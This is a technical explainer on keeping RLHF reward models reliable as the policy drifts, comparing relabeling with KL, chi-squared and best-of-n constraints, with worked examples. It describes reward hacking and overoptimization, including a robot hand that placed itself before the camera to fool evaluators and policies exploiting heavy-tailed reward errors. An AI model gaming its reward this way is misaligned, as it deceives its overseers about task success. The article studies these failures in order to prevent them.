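# Fresh expert labels or policy constraints: two ways to keep a reward model reliable during training

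## How a reward model loses coverage when the policy changes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgments to score the outputs of another model. Developers of language models rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), experts judge a limited set of outputs, and the reward model learns to imitate their judgments. It then scores every output that the language model produces during training, in place of the experts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still counts reward models among the most important tools of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into a usable one.

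The experts judged outputs from the language model before training changed it. The longer training runs, the more often the reward model has to score outputs unlike any the experts have seen.

### From expert labels to a trained policy

The model under training is the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over the outputs it might produce. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described the pipeline in a form that later work has largely kept. Their policy wrote short summaries of Reddit posts. It began as a language model that they had fine-tuned on summaries by people, and this starting model also served as the reference policy, the fixed model from which developers measure how far the policy has moved. They drew pairs of summaries of the same post from several sources, the current policy among them, and asked paid labelers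 which summary was better. One such judgment is an expert label, and the dataset they released holds 64,832 of them. (The "experts" were contractors whom OpenAI had trained for the task. In other projects they may be physicians or programmers.)

The reward model is itself a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

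P(the expert prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores imply that experts are equally likely to choose either output, and a lead of 1 implies that they choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the output the expert chose and y⁻ is the one the expert rejected. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the chosen output leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The same text warns that the reward model's extrapolation away from the labeled data is "learned rather than observed".

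Next, developers train the policy. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the fact that the penalized problem has an exact solution. If π₀ is the reference policy and β the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solve this for the reward, and r(x, y) equals β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for every output to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so that term cancels, and the loss for a labeled pair becomes

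−ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Developers can minimize this loss directly on the labeled pairs, without sampling from the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results at least as good as those of PPO-based methods, with almost no tuning, but left open how the resulting policy generalizes to outputs unlike the labeled ones.

### Coverage, density ratio and KL divergence

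Coverage, or overlap, is the degree to which the outputs a policy now produces were also likely under the policy whose outputs the experts labeled (the labeled policy, for short, which is often the reference policy too). For a single output one can express it as a density ratio: the output's probability under the current policy, π(y), divided by its probability under the labeled policy, μ(y). KL divergence condenses the whole distribution into one figure. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over outputs drawn from the current policy,

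KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/μ(y)]

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero.

Take one prompt with three possible outputs.

| Output | Labeled policy | Trained policy | Density ratio | Contribution to KL (nats) | Expected number in 1,000 labeled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.22 | 900 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.16 | 90 |
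| C | 0.01 | 0.70 | 70 | 2.97 | 10 |

The policy has moved about 2.9 nats, almost entirely because of C, which now makes up 70% of its outputs but appeared only about ten times in the experts' sample. Making the old sample represent the new policy requires weighting each labeled output by its density ratio. The 900 As then count as 100, the 90 Bs as 200, and the ten Cs as 700, so any weighted average depends mostly on ten outputs. The usual formula for effective sample size divides 1,000 by the mean squared weight, here 49.5, which gives about 20. Coverage is even worse for comparisons, because both outputs have to appear in the same pair. About two in 1,000 pairs drawn from the labeled policy compare B with C, while the trained policy produces about 280 such pairs in 1,000.

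KL divergence can also be low when coverage is poor, because it averages the log density ratio over the policy's outputs. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) instead defines coverage by the largest density ratio, and shows that this ratio can be enormous even when the KL divergence is bounded. Suppose a policy produces some output once in a hundred times, and the policy whose outputs were labeled produced it once in a billion. The density ratio for that output is ten million, but the output adds only 0.16 nats to the KL divergence.

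Song and colleagues' main theorem shows that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only under global coverage, which means that one ceiling on the density ratio holds for every possible policy. (In the example the ceiling is 100, for a policy that produces only C.) Training against a reward model needs such a ceiling only for policies within a given KL distance of the reference policy, because it samples from the policy during training and can limit that distance directly. The DPO loss is computed only on outputs in the dataset, so probability can shift to outputs that no expert judged, and Song and colleagues prove that the KL divergence can then be infinite. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit DPO with removing the error that arises when a reward model must generalize to unfamiliar outputs. That seems too generous, because under DPO the policy itself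 must generalize to those outputs, with less to constrain it.

### Why more labels of the old kind need not help

Buying more labels on outputs of the same starting policy helps somewhat when an output is rare, since 100,000 labeled outputs would contain about 1,000 Cs. But Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even an unlimited supply of these labels can leave the reward model wrong.

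They argue that, given unlimited labels, training finds the reward model parameters that fit best on average over the starting policy's outputs. Each later step of policy training needs the parameters that fit best over the current policy's outputs. The first set can fit those outputs no better than the second, and typically fits them equally well only at the first update. After that, the estimate is typically inconsistent, meaning that no amount of data from the starting policy will bring it to the right parameters. The estimated direction for improving the policy depends on the reward model's scores, so it is generally inconsistent too, and training may never reach the best policy.

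The argument in this section depends on the assumption that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the experts' judgment exactly. If some setting did, it would be the best fit for every policy's outputs. Because a language model gives every output at least a tiny probability, training on enough old labels would eventually find that setting. A change in the policy would then increase the number of old labels needed, but the final reward model would still be correct. A reward model that cannot match the experts exactly must make errors somewhere, and training pushes those errors toward the kinds of outputs that have few labels.

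Let the three outputs A, B and C be answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. The experts' own rewards for them are 0, 1 and −1, because they like the extra detail in B and find C bloated. Suppose that the reward model can only give a constant number of points per hundred words. Most labeled pairs of distinct outputs compare A with B, so the best fit is about +0.5 points per hundred words, and even unlimited labels from the same policy would not change that. This reward model ranks 89% of the distinct pairs from the labeled policy in the experts' order, but only 9% of those from the trained policy. If the same model were fitted to the trained policy's pairs instead, it would give about −0.86 points per hundred words, favoring shorter answers.

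The policy also moves toward C because C has the highest score. By the formula behind DPO, a β of 0.16 would change the labeled policy's probabilities to 0.11, 0.25 and 0.64, close to those of the trained policy in the table. From the labeled policy to the trained policy, the average proxy reward (the trained reward model's score) rises from 0.56 to 1.30, while the average gold reward (the score by the standard that the reward model imitates) falls from 0.08 to −0.50. Overoptimization is training past the point where raising the proxy reward still raises the gold reward.

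Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in a deliberately small experiment. The policy picks points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface with a known formula, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Real reward models are much more flexible than this one. Ackermann and colleagues assert that even those models generally cannot fully represent the experts' judgment, but they do not measure the gap, and their inequality does not quantify the harm.

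Evidence from robotics supports this. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compared reward models trained on 200 to 2,000 preference queries and found that the standard ones improved slightly, then stopped improving. The paper's explanation is that extra samples made these models rely more on features that merely accompany success. (The paper proposes a competing method, so its diagnosis of the baselines calls for some caution.) Even a sufficiently complex reward model can fail this way. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that many reward functions can fit the same correct labels, even an infinite number of labels, and still differ on other inputs.

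DPO has a related problem when the policy cannot express the experts' reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the nearest reward the policy can express, and that what counts as nearest depends on how many times experts compared each pair. The paper gives an example with three outputs whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first output's probability only by lowering the second's. If most of the labels compare the first output with the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and raises its probability, which lowers the probability of the second output, the best of the three. Average reward falls below its starting value. The labels are unlimited and free of error, and the starting policy gives all three outputs equal probability, so missing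 coverage in the usual sense does not explain the drop.

### Too few labels, and experts who judge wrongly

Reward models also fail for other reasons, which need different remedies. A reward model trained on too few labels gives unreliable scores even on the old policy's outputs. More labels of the same kind help in this case, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 percentage points of validation accuracy each time they doubled their labels, and about 1.8 each time they doubled the size of the reward model. Developers can detect a shortage of labels by testing the reward model on labeled pairs held out of training. This test doesn't detect a loss of coverage, because the held-out pairs also come from the old policy, and the one-idea model above would still score 89% on them.

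Expert error is a separate problem from lost coverage, because a reward model that imitated mistaken experts perfectly on every possible output would still be wrong. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people trained from two-dimensional images. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which the evaluators could not distinguish from grasping. Fresh labels from the same evaluators would repeat the mistake. Evaluators can also honestly disagree. In the Reddit project, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise, ambiguous preferences and distribution shift as separate problems, and recommends repeated data collection for distribution shift.

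In practice, these causes occur together. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, until its scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. The reward model had limited capacity, few labels and a narrow range of summaries to learn from, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the failure.

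### Two responses

Developers who want to restore coverage can bring the labels to the policy or keep the policy near the labels. Relabeling does the former: experts judge outputs of the current policy, and the developers retrain the reward model with the new labels. In the example they would buy comparisons that involve C and learn that the experts dislike it. This costs money and expert time, and it has to happen again once the policy has moved on. Casper and colleagues note that timing matters too, since relabeling too often wastes information in the labels already bought, while waiting too long lets the policy reach regions where the reward model is unreliable. (Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old labels instead, to avoid the expense.)

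A policy constraint is any rule that limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, and it needs no new labels. A constraint that held C near its original 1% would have prevented the fall in gold reward. It would also have prevented a gain if C had been the best of the three answers, and ten examples of C in a thousand labeled outputs are weak evidence of whether C is better or worse than the others.

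## Keeping the policy close to the labeled data

The most common policy constraint is a penalty inside the reward itself. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style and to summarize articles. In place of the reward model's score r(x, y), they gave the policy

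R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

The penalty lowers an output's reward if the current policy π is more likely to produce it than the reference policy π₀ is, and raises the reward if π is less likely to. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence of π from π₀. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were still valid and to keep the outputs varied. For the book passages, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

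### How the penalty limits movement

The policy with the highest average penalized reward is the one behind DPO: π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this for r and substitute the result into R. For a single prompt, the average penalized reward of any policy π then comes to

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so no policy can beat π*.

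In the earlier example, the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward model awards half a point per hundred words. The best policy depends on β as follows.

| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Density ratio of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 26 |
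| 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.7 | 64 |

Halving β squares the factor e^(r/β), which is why C's share climbs so steeply. (Average gold reward rises from 0.08 to 0.14 at β = 0.5 and is back down to 0.06 at β = 0.25.)

PPO reaches this optimum only approximately. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

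e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one set of their runs. A measured divergence of 8.4 nats raises β by 0.5%. At 10 nats the error is at its limit and β rises by 2%, the most one update allows, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The controller holds the average distance steady but does not measure which outputs account for it.

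### Early stopping

Developers can also leave out the penalty and stop training sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, three quarters of the divergence comes in the second half of a run, so stopping somewhat early avoids much of it.

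In the same paper, Gao and colleagues tested whether a penalty has any effect that stopping training early doesn't. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the experts. It supplied 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which were held back for validation. In the penalty experiment, the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters, and only the strength of the penalty varied. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. At any given KL divergence, a penalty increased proxy reward but did not measurably increase gold reward. The penalty made gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have.

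This fits the formula for π*, the policy with the most proxy reward obtainable at its KL divergence. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward seems to have been entirely error. The finding counts against expecting a penalized policy to be better than an unpenalized one at the same KL divergence. It doesn't count against limiting how far the policy moves, since early stopping does that too.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly kept PPO's defaults. Their runs without a penalty were still constrained, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This indirectly slows the policy's movement away from the reference policy. The indirect constraint appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not say why.

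### Capping best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a cap on n is a policy constraint. The resulting divergence has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy, let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that a given output outscores. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the density ratio because the uniform density is 1. The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over the selected outputs. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the result is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This formula is exact if no two outputs tie and an upper bound if some do. It gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n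 = 1,000. Gao and colleagues used n up to 60,000, which gives 10 nats.

Best-of-n also caps the density ratio. An output is at most n times as likely to appear in n draws as in one, so best-of-16 makes no output more than 16 times as common as before. A KL penalty places only an exponential bound on this ratio. In the example, best-of-10 and a penalty with β = 0.25 both move the policy about 0.9 nats, but best-of-10 selects C 10% of the time, while the penalized policy produces it 26%.

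The same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. A KL limit that one team found safe for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for PPO.

### Moving the reference policy

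Penalizing the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy eventually prevents useful changes. Developers can replace the reference at intervals with a copy of the current policy, or make it a running average of earlier versions. Each replacement lowers the penalty, so the policy can change further.

If the developers reset the reference after the policy reaches its optimum and keep the same reward model, the formula for π* multiplies every probability by e^(r/β) again in the next stage. After k stages, the policy is the same as after a single stage with penalty β/k. At β = 0.5, C's share in the example rises from 1% to 6%, then 26%, then 60%. Each stage moves the policy at most about 0.3 nats from its current reference, but after three stages it is 2.5 nats from the policy whose outputs the experts judged. A reset preserves coverage only if the experts also label outputs of the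 new reference policy.

The same caution applies to a fixed reference policy. Theoretical work usually assumes that the reference policy also produced the labeled outputs. If those outputs came from another source, staying close to the reference policy does not ensure that the labeled data cover what the trained policy produces.

### What a KL limit guarantees

The density ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy determines how much a reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs can affect the trained policy. Song and colleagues use this ratio to prove a guarantee for training with a KL penalty of weight β. Suppose the reward model has mean squared error ε on the reference policy's outputs and its scores always lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most 2R′/β. Let M be the largest density ratio that any policy within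 that limit can have. Because a comparison involves two outputs, moving from the labeled pairs to the pairs that matter for the new policy multiplies the average squared error by at most M². The policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most a constant times M√ε, the square root of the bound on that error.

"Best" here means the highest gold reward minus the KL penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the highest possible gold reward. DPO's guarantee has the same form but replaces M with the global ceiling described earlier. Raheja and Pochhi attribute this weakness to DPO enforcing its KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during optimization.

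The assumption of limited scores is essential, because ordinary RLHF fails in the same way as DPO if the reward model can give an unlimited score to an output that the reference policy never produces. Developers can prevent this by clipping the reward model's scores, as many already do, but DPO's implicit reward, β ln(π/π₀), has no natural limit to clip at.

Song and colleagues also tried adding the missing constraint to DPO. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the labeled pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled outputs of the current policy. They tested it on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, adding the penalty reduced the divergence from 45 to 27 nats and raised the win rate from 42% to 46%. For one with 2.8 billion, it reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44% to 51%.

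### Where KL divergence fails as a measure

M is the weak point of the guarantee. Song and colleagues note that if a policy is k nats from the reference policy and produces some output with probability p, that output's density ratio can be as large as about e^(k/p). If k is 0.1 and p is 0.01, the ratio can reach about 22,000.

Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability onto a single output that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. This adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, about a hundredth of the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in the runs above. But 10,000 labeled outputs from the reference policy have only a 1% chance of including this output, so the reward model would almost certainly have to extrapolate to score it.

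The effect of mis-scoring a small share of outputs depends on how large the errors can be. If rewards range over a few points, errors on 1% of the outputs shift the average score by at most a few hundredths of a point. But if the reward model's errors have no practical limit, errors on that 1% could shift the average much further.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and examines what a KL penalty can achieve when the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, so that e^(tx) · P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

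*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, then some policies combine an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. These policies make a few extreme outputs slightly less rare. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, raising the share of outputs that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the share that scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), either change would add about 10 nats.

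If gold reward is light-tailed, the extreme scores are almost entirely error. As the KL divergence approaches zero, such a policy's gold reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's, no matter how high its proxy reward gets. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises average gold reward without limit. Independence matters a good deal. Suppose that gold reward follows a standard normal distribution and that the reward model errs only on outputs with gold rewards between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. All the tails are light, but if a developer accepts only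 outputs above a very high proxy score, nearly all of them will have gold rewards between −1 and 1, because a score that high is more likely to come from a large error than from a high gold reward.

Existing reward models do not look heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the original policy and gained less than 0.03 points of average reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme ones.

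The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the reference policy, not that PPO will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would both keep growing. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL divergence, including the kind that a controller enforces. Under such a limit, a policy can pay for more extreme exploits by using them less often or by letting its ordinary outputs get worse. Once exploits supply nearly all the reward, worse ordinary outputs are the cheaper option. (This is an informal argument about a toy model.)

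Clipping the scores removes the heavy tail, consistent with the limit that Song and colleagues assume. But clipping has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for instance, receives the same penalty for a huge loss as for a large one.

Heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, if their reward models resembled those that Kwa and colleagues tested. Kwa and colleagues instead attribute it to dependence between error and gold reward, since the outputs that the reward model overrates most may also tend to be bad. A KL penalty offers no general protection against such dependence.

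### Penalties based on chi-squared divergence

Instead of the logarithm of the density ratio, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, average the ratio itself. Their coverage coefficient is

C = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π₀(y)

and chi-squared divergence, in their convention, is (C − 1)/2. For the policy that moved 1% of its probability, C is about 101, although the KL divergence is only 0.08. For the trained policy in the first table of the three-answer example, C is 49.5, the same number that cut 1,000 labeled outputs to an effective 20.

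C also measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If the mean squared error on labeled outputs is ε, the average error on the new policy's outputs is at most √(C · ε), apart from small constants. The bound follows from writing the new policy's average error as an average over the labeled outputs, weighted by the density ratio, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Heavy tails are less dangerous when the constraint limits C. In the 1/t³ example, the second move adds far fewer nats than the first, but it raises C from about 100,000 to about 100 million. A limit on C keeps the average error finite as long as the error has a finite variance under the reference policy.

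C is at least e^KL, so a large KL divergence always means poor coverage, though a small one doesn't guarantee good coverage. The smaller DPO policy that Song and colleagues trained had a KL divergence of 45 nats, which puts C above 10¹⁹ and makes a worst-case guarantee useless. The policy still won 42% of its comparisons, so models evidently generalize much better than the worst case.

Developers can use this measure in training by subtracting β · π/π₀ from the score instead of β · ln(π/π₀). An output that has become 10,000 times as common then loses 10,000β points rather than 9.2β. Huang and colleagues adapt DPO in this way with an algorithm called χPO. It replaces ln z in the DPO loss with z + ln z, where z is the density ratio π/π₀, and clips the resulting reward differences. It keeps the logarithm so that the DPO derivation still works. With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under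 this mixed penalty has density ratios of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under the KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the labels cover. The shortfall against a comparison policy is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of labeled pairs and C is that policy's coverage coefficient, so poor coverage of other policies doesn't weaken the result. The proof assumes that experts follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the labeled pairs came from the reference policy, that reward differences are limited, and that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the exact optimum. The last assumption excludes the case that worried Ackermann and colleagues, in which no parameters fit the experts' judgment everywhere. The bound also grows exponentially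 with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that developers can't observe. If experts' preferences do not come from a single underlying reward, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee in general.

An example from the paper shows the difference in behavior. With n labeled pairs, the reference policy produces a safe output half the time, a worthless one almost half the time, and each of two rare outputs with probability 1/(2n). The safe output is worth 0.5. One rare output is worth 1 and the other 0, but there is a fair chance that neither appears in the labels, and the reward model may then confuse the two. For n = 10,000, the best policies under that mistaken reward model are these:

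| Penalty | Safe output, β = 0.1 | Overrated rare output, β = 0.1 | Safe output, β = 0.05 | Overrated rare output, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 98% | 1.5% | 31% | 69% |
| Mixed chi-squared and KL | 96% | 0.03% | 99.9% | 0.05% |

A KL penalty with β = 0.1 works well in this version of the example, but the choice of β leaves little room for error. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction in which the penalty fails for every β.

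A small experiment compared χPO with DPO by using each to train a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries and having GPT-4o judge the results. At a standard setting (β = 0.05 and one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48% and DPO 38%. At β = 0.005 and one pass, χPO still won 51% and DPO only 15%. The last comparison somewhat favors χPO, because the same β is a much stronger constraint in χPO than in DPO. A comparison at equal KL divergence would be fairer. Also, neither method is PPO with a KL penalty.

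Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at chi-squared divergence without assuming that the reward model can match the experts. They require only that proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation on the behavior of the reference policy, and they speak of reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves gold reward below the reference policy's level. For a single prompt the argument is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let c be their correlation. The proxy reward then equals c times the gold reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − c². A policy with coverage coefficient C can change the average remainder by at most √((1 − c²)(C − 1)), so

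gain in gold reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²)(C − 1))]/c

In the three-answer example, c is 0.58. The policy for β = 0.5 gains 0.62 standard deviations of proxy reward, and the square root is 0.53. These values guarantee a gold gain of at least 0.15, and the actual gain is 0.20. The trained policy from the earlier example, at 2.9 nats, gains 4.3 standard deviations of proxy reward, but the square root is 5.7, so it has no guarantee, and its gold reward falls by 1.9. With a higher correlation, a policy can move further from the reference policy and still have a guarantee. Developers can estimate the correlation from labels on the reference policy's own outputs.

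For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces over time. A small change in one action can lead an agent into situations that the reference policy never reached, and comparing only action probabilities may miss this. They tested the approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, and report higher true reward in all four than with penalties on action probabilities. They also report that results were less sensitive to the penalty's strength with chi-squared divergence than with KL. Because nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in such settings, they trained a separate network to estimate the divergence. The mathematical guarantee does not cover that network's errors.

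## What policy constraints cost in capability

A policy constraint blocks improvements as well as exploits of the reward model. If the reference policy rarely produces the best answers to a prompt, training has to move the policy some distance before it gives them regularly, and a tight limit stops the policy short of that point. The loss in capability depends on how good the reference policy already is and how far developers can trust the reward.

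### The most that a KL limit allows

Suppose that the gold rewards of the reference policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the developers know every gold reward exactly. As shown earlier, under a penalty of weight β no policy can have an average penalized reward above β ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs. For normally distributed rewards, β ln Z equals μ + σ²/(2β). A policy within K nats of the reference policy pays a penalty of at most βK, so its gain in average reward satisfies

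gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This is true for every positive β. The right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove the ceiling in much the same way in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their version applies to any method of turning labels into a policy.

A limit of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, 8 nats allow 4σ, and 32 nats allow 8σ, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the divergence. About one in 44 of the reference policy's outputs is at least 2σ better than average, one in 32,000 is at least 4σ better, and one in 1.6 quadrillion is at least 8σ better. The 8σ maximum is mostly theoretical, because nobody can check that rewards stay normally distributed that far out. At small divergences, developers can get close to the maximum. Best-of-16, for example, moves the policy 1.8 nats and gains 1.77σ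 out of a possible 1.92σ if it selects by gold reward.

Errors in the reward model reduce how much the policy can gain from the same amount of movement. Gao and colleagues work out a mild case, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gold reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in proxy reward, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the proxy reward. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, the fraction is one half and the ceiling falls to σ√K. More movement would still always increase gold reward in this case, but in their experiments gold reward eventually fell, so the reward models must have made errors of some other kind. They mainly suspect errors on outputs unlike those in the training data.

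### Too little movement and too much

For reinforcement learning, they summarized the rise and fall of gold reward in one formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, in units that give gold reward a variance of one. α and β are fitted constants, and β is not a penalty weight. The gold model and the policy were the same sizes as in the penalty experiment, and the proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The same α fitted reward models of every size, while β became smaller as the reward model grew.

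Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts its peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.35, the curve looks like this:

| KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 45% |
| 9 | 3 | 1.85 | 82% |
| 41 | 6.4 | 2.24 | 100% |
| 144 | 12 | 1.56 | 70% |
| 303 | 17.4 | 0 | 0% |

A developer who stops at 9 nats gives up 0.39 points, and one who continues to 144 nats gives up 0.68. The formula implies that, for any α and β, stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence gives up 15% of the peak gain, while going to four times the best divergence gives up 39%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore err toward stopping early.

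The peak is hard to locate in advance. It would lie at 106 nats if β were 0.30 and at 20 nats if β were 0.40. But the curve is fairly flat near the top, so a developer who stopped at 41 nats would lose only about 8% of the attainable gain in either case.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. With the values above, it exceeds the σ√(2K) ceiling when the KL divergence is below about 0.09 nats. For best-of-n, they fitted a different curve, d(α − βd), to data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not need a different limit.

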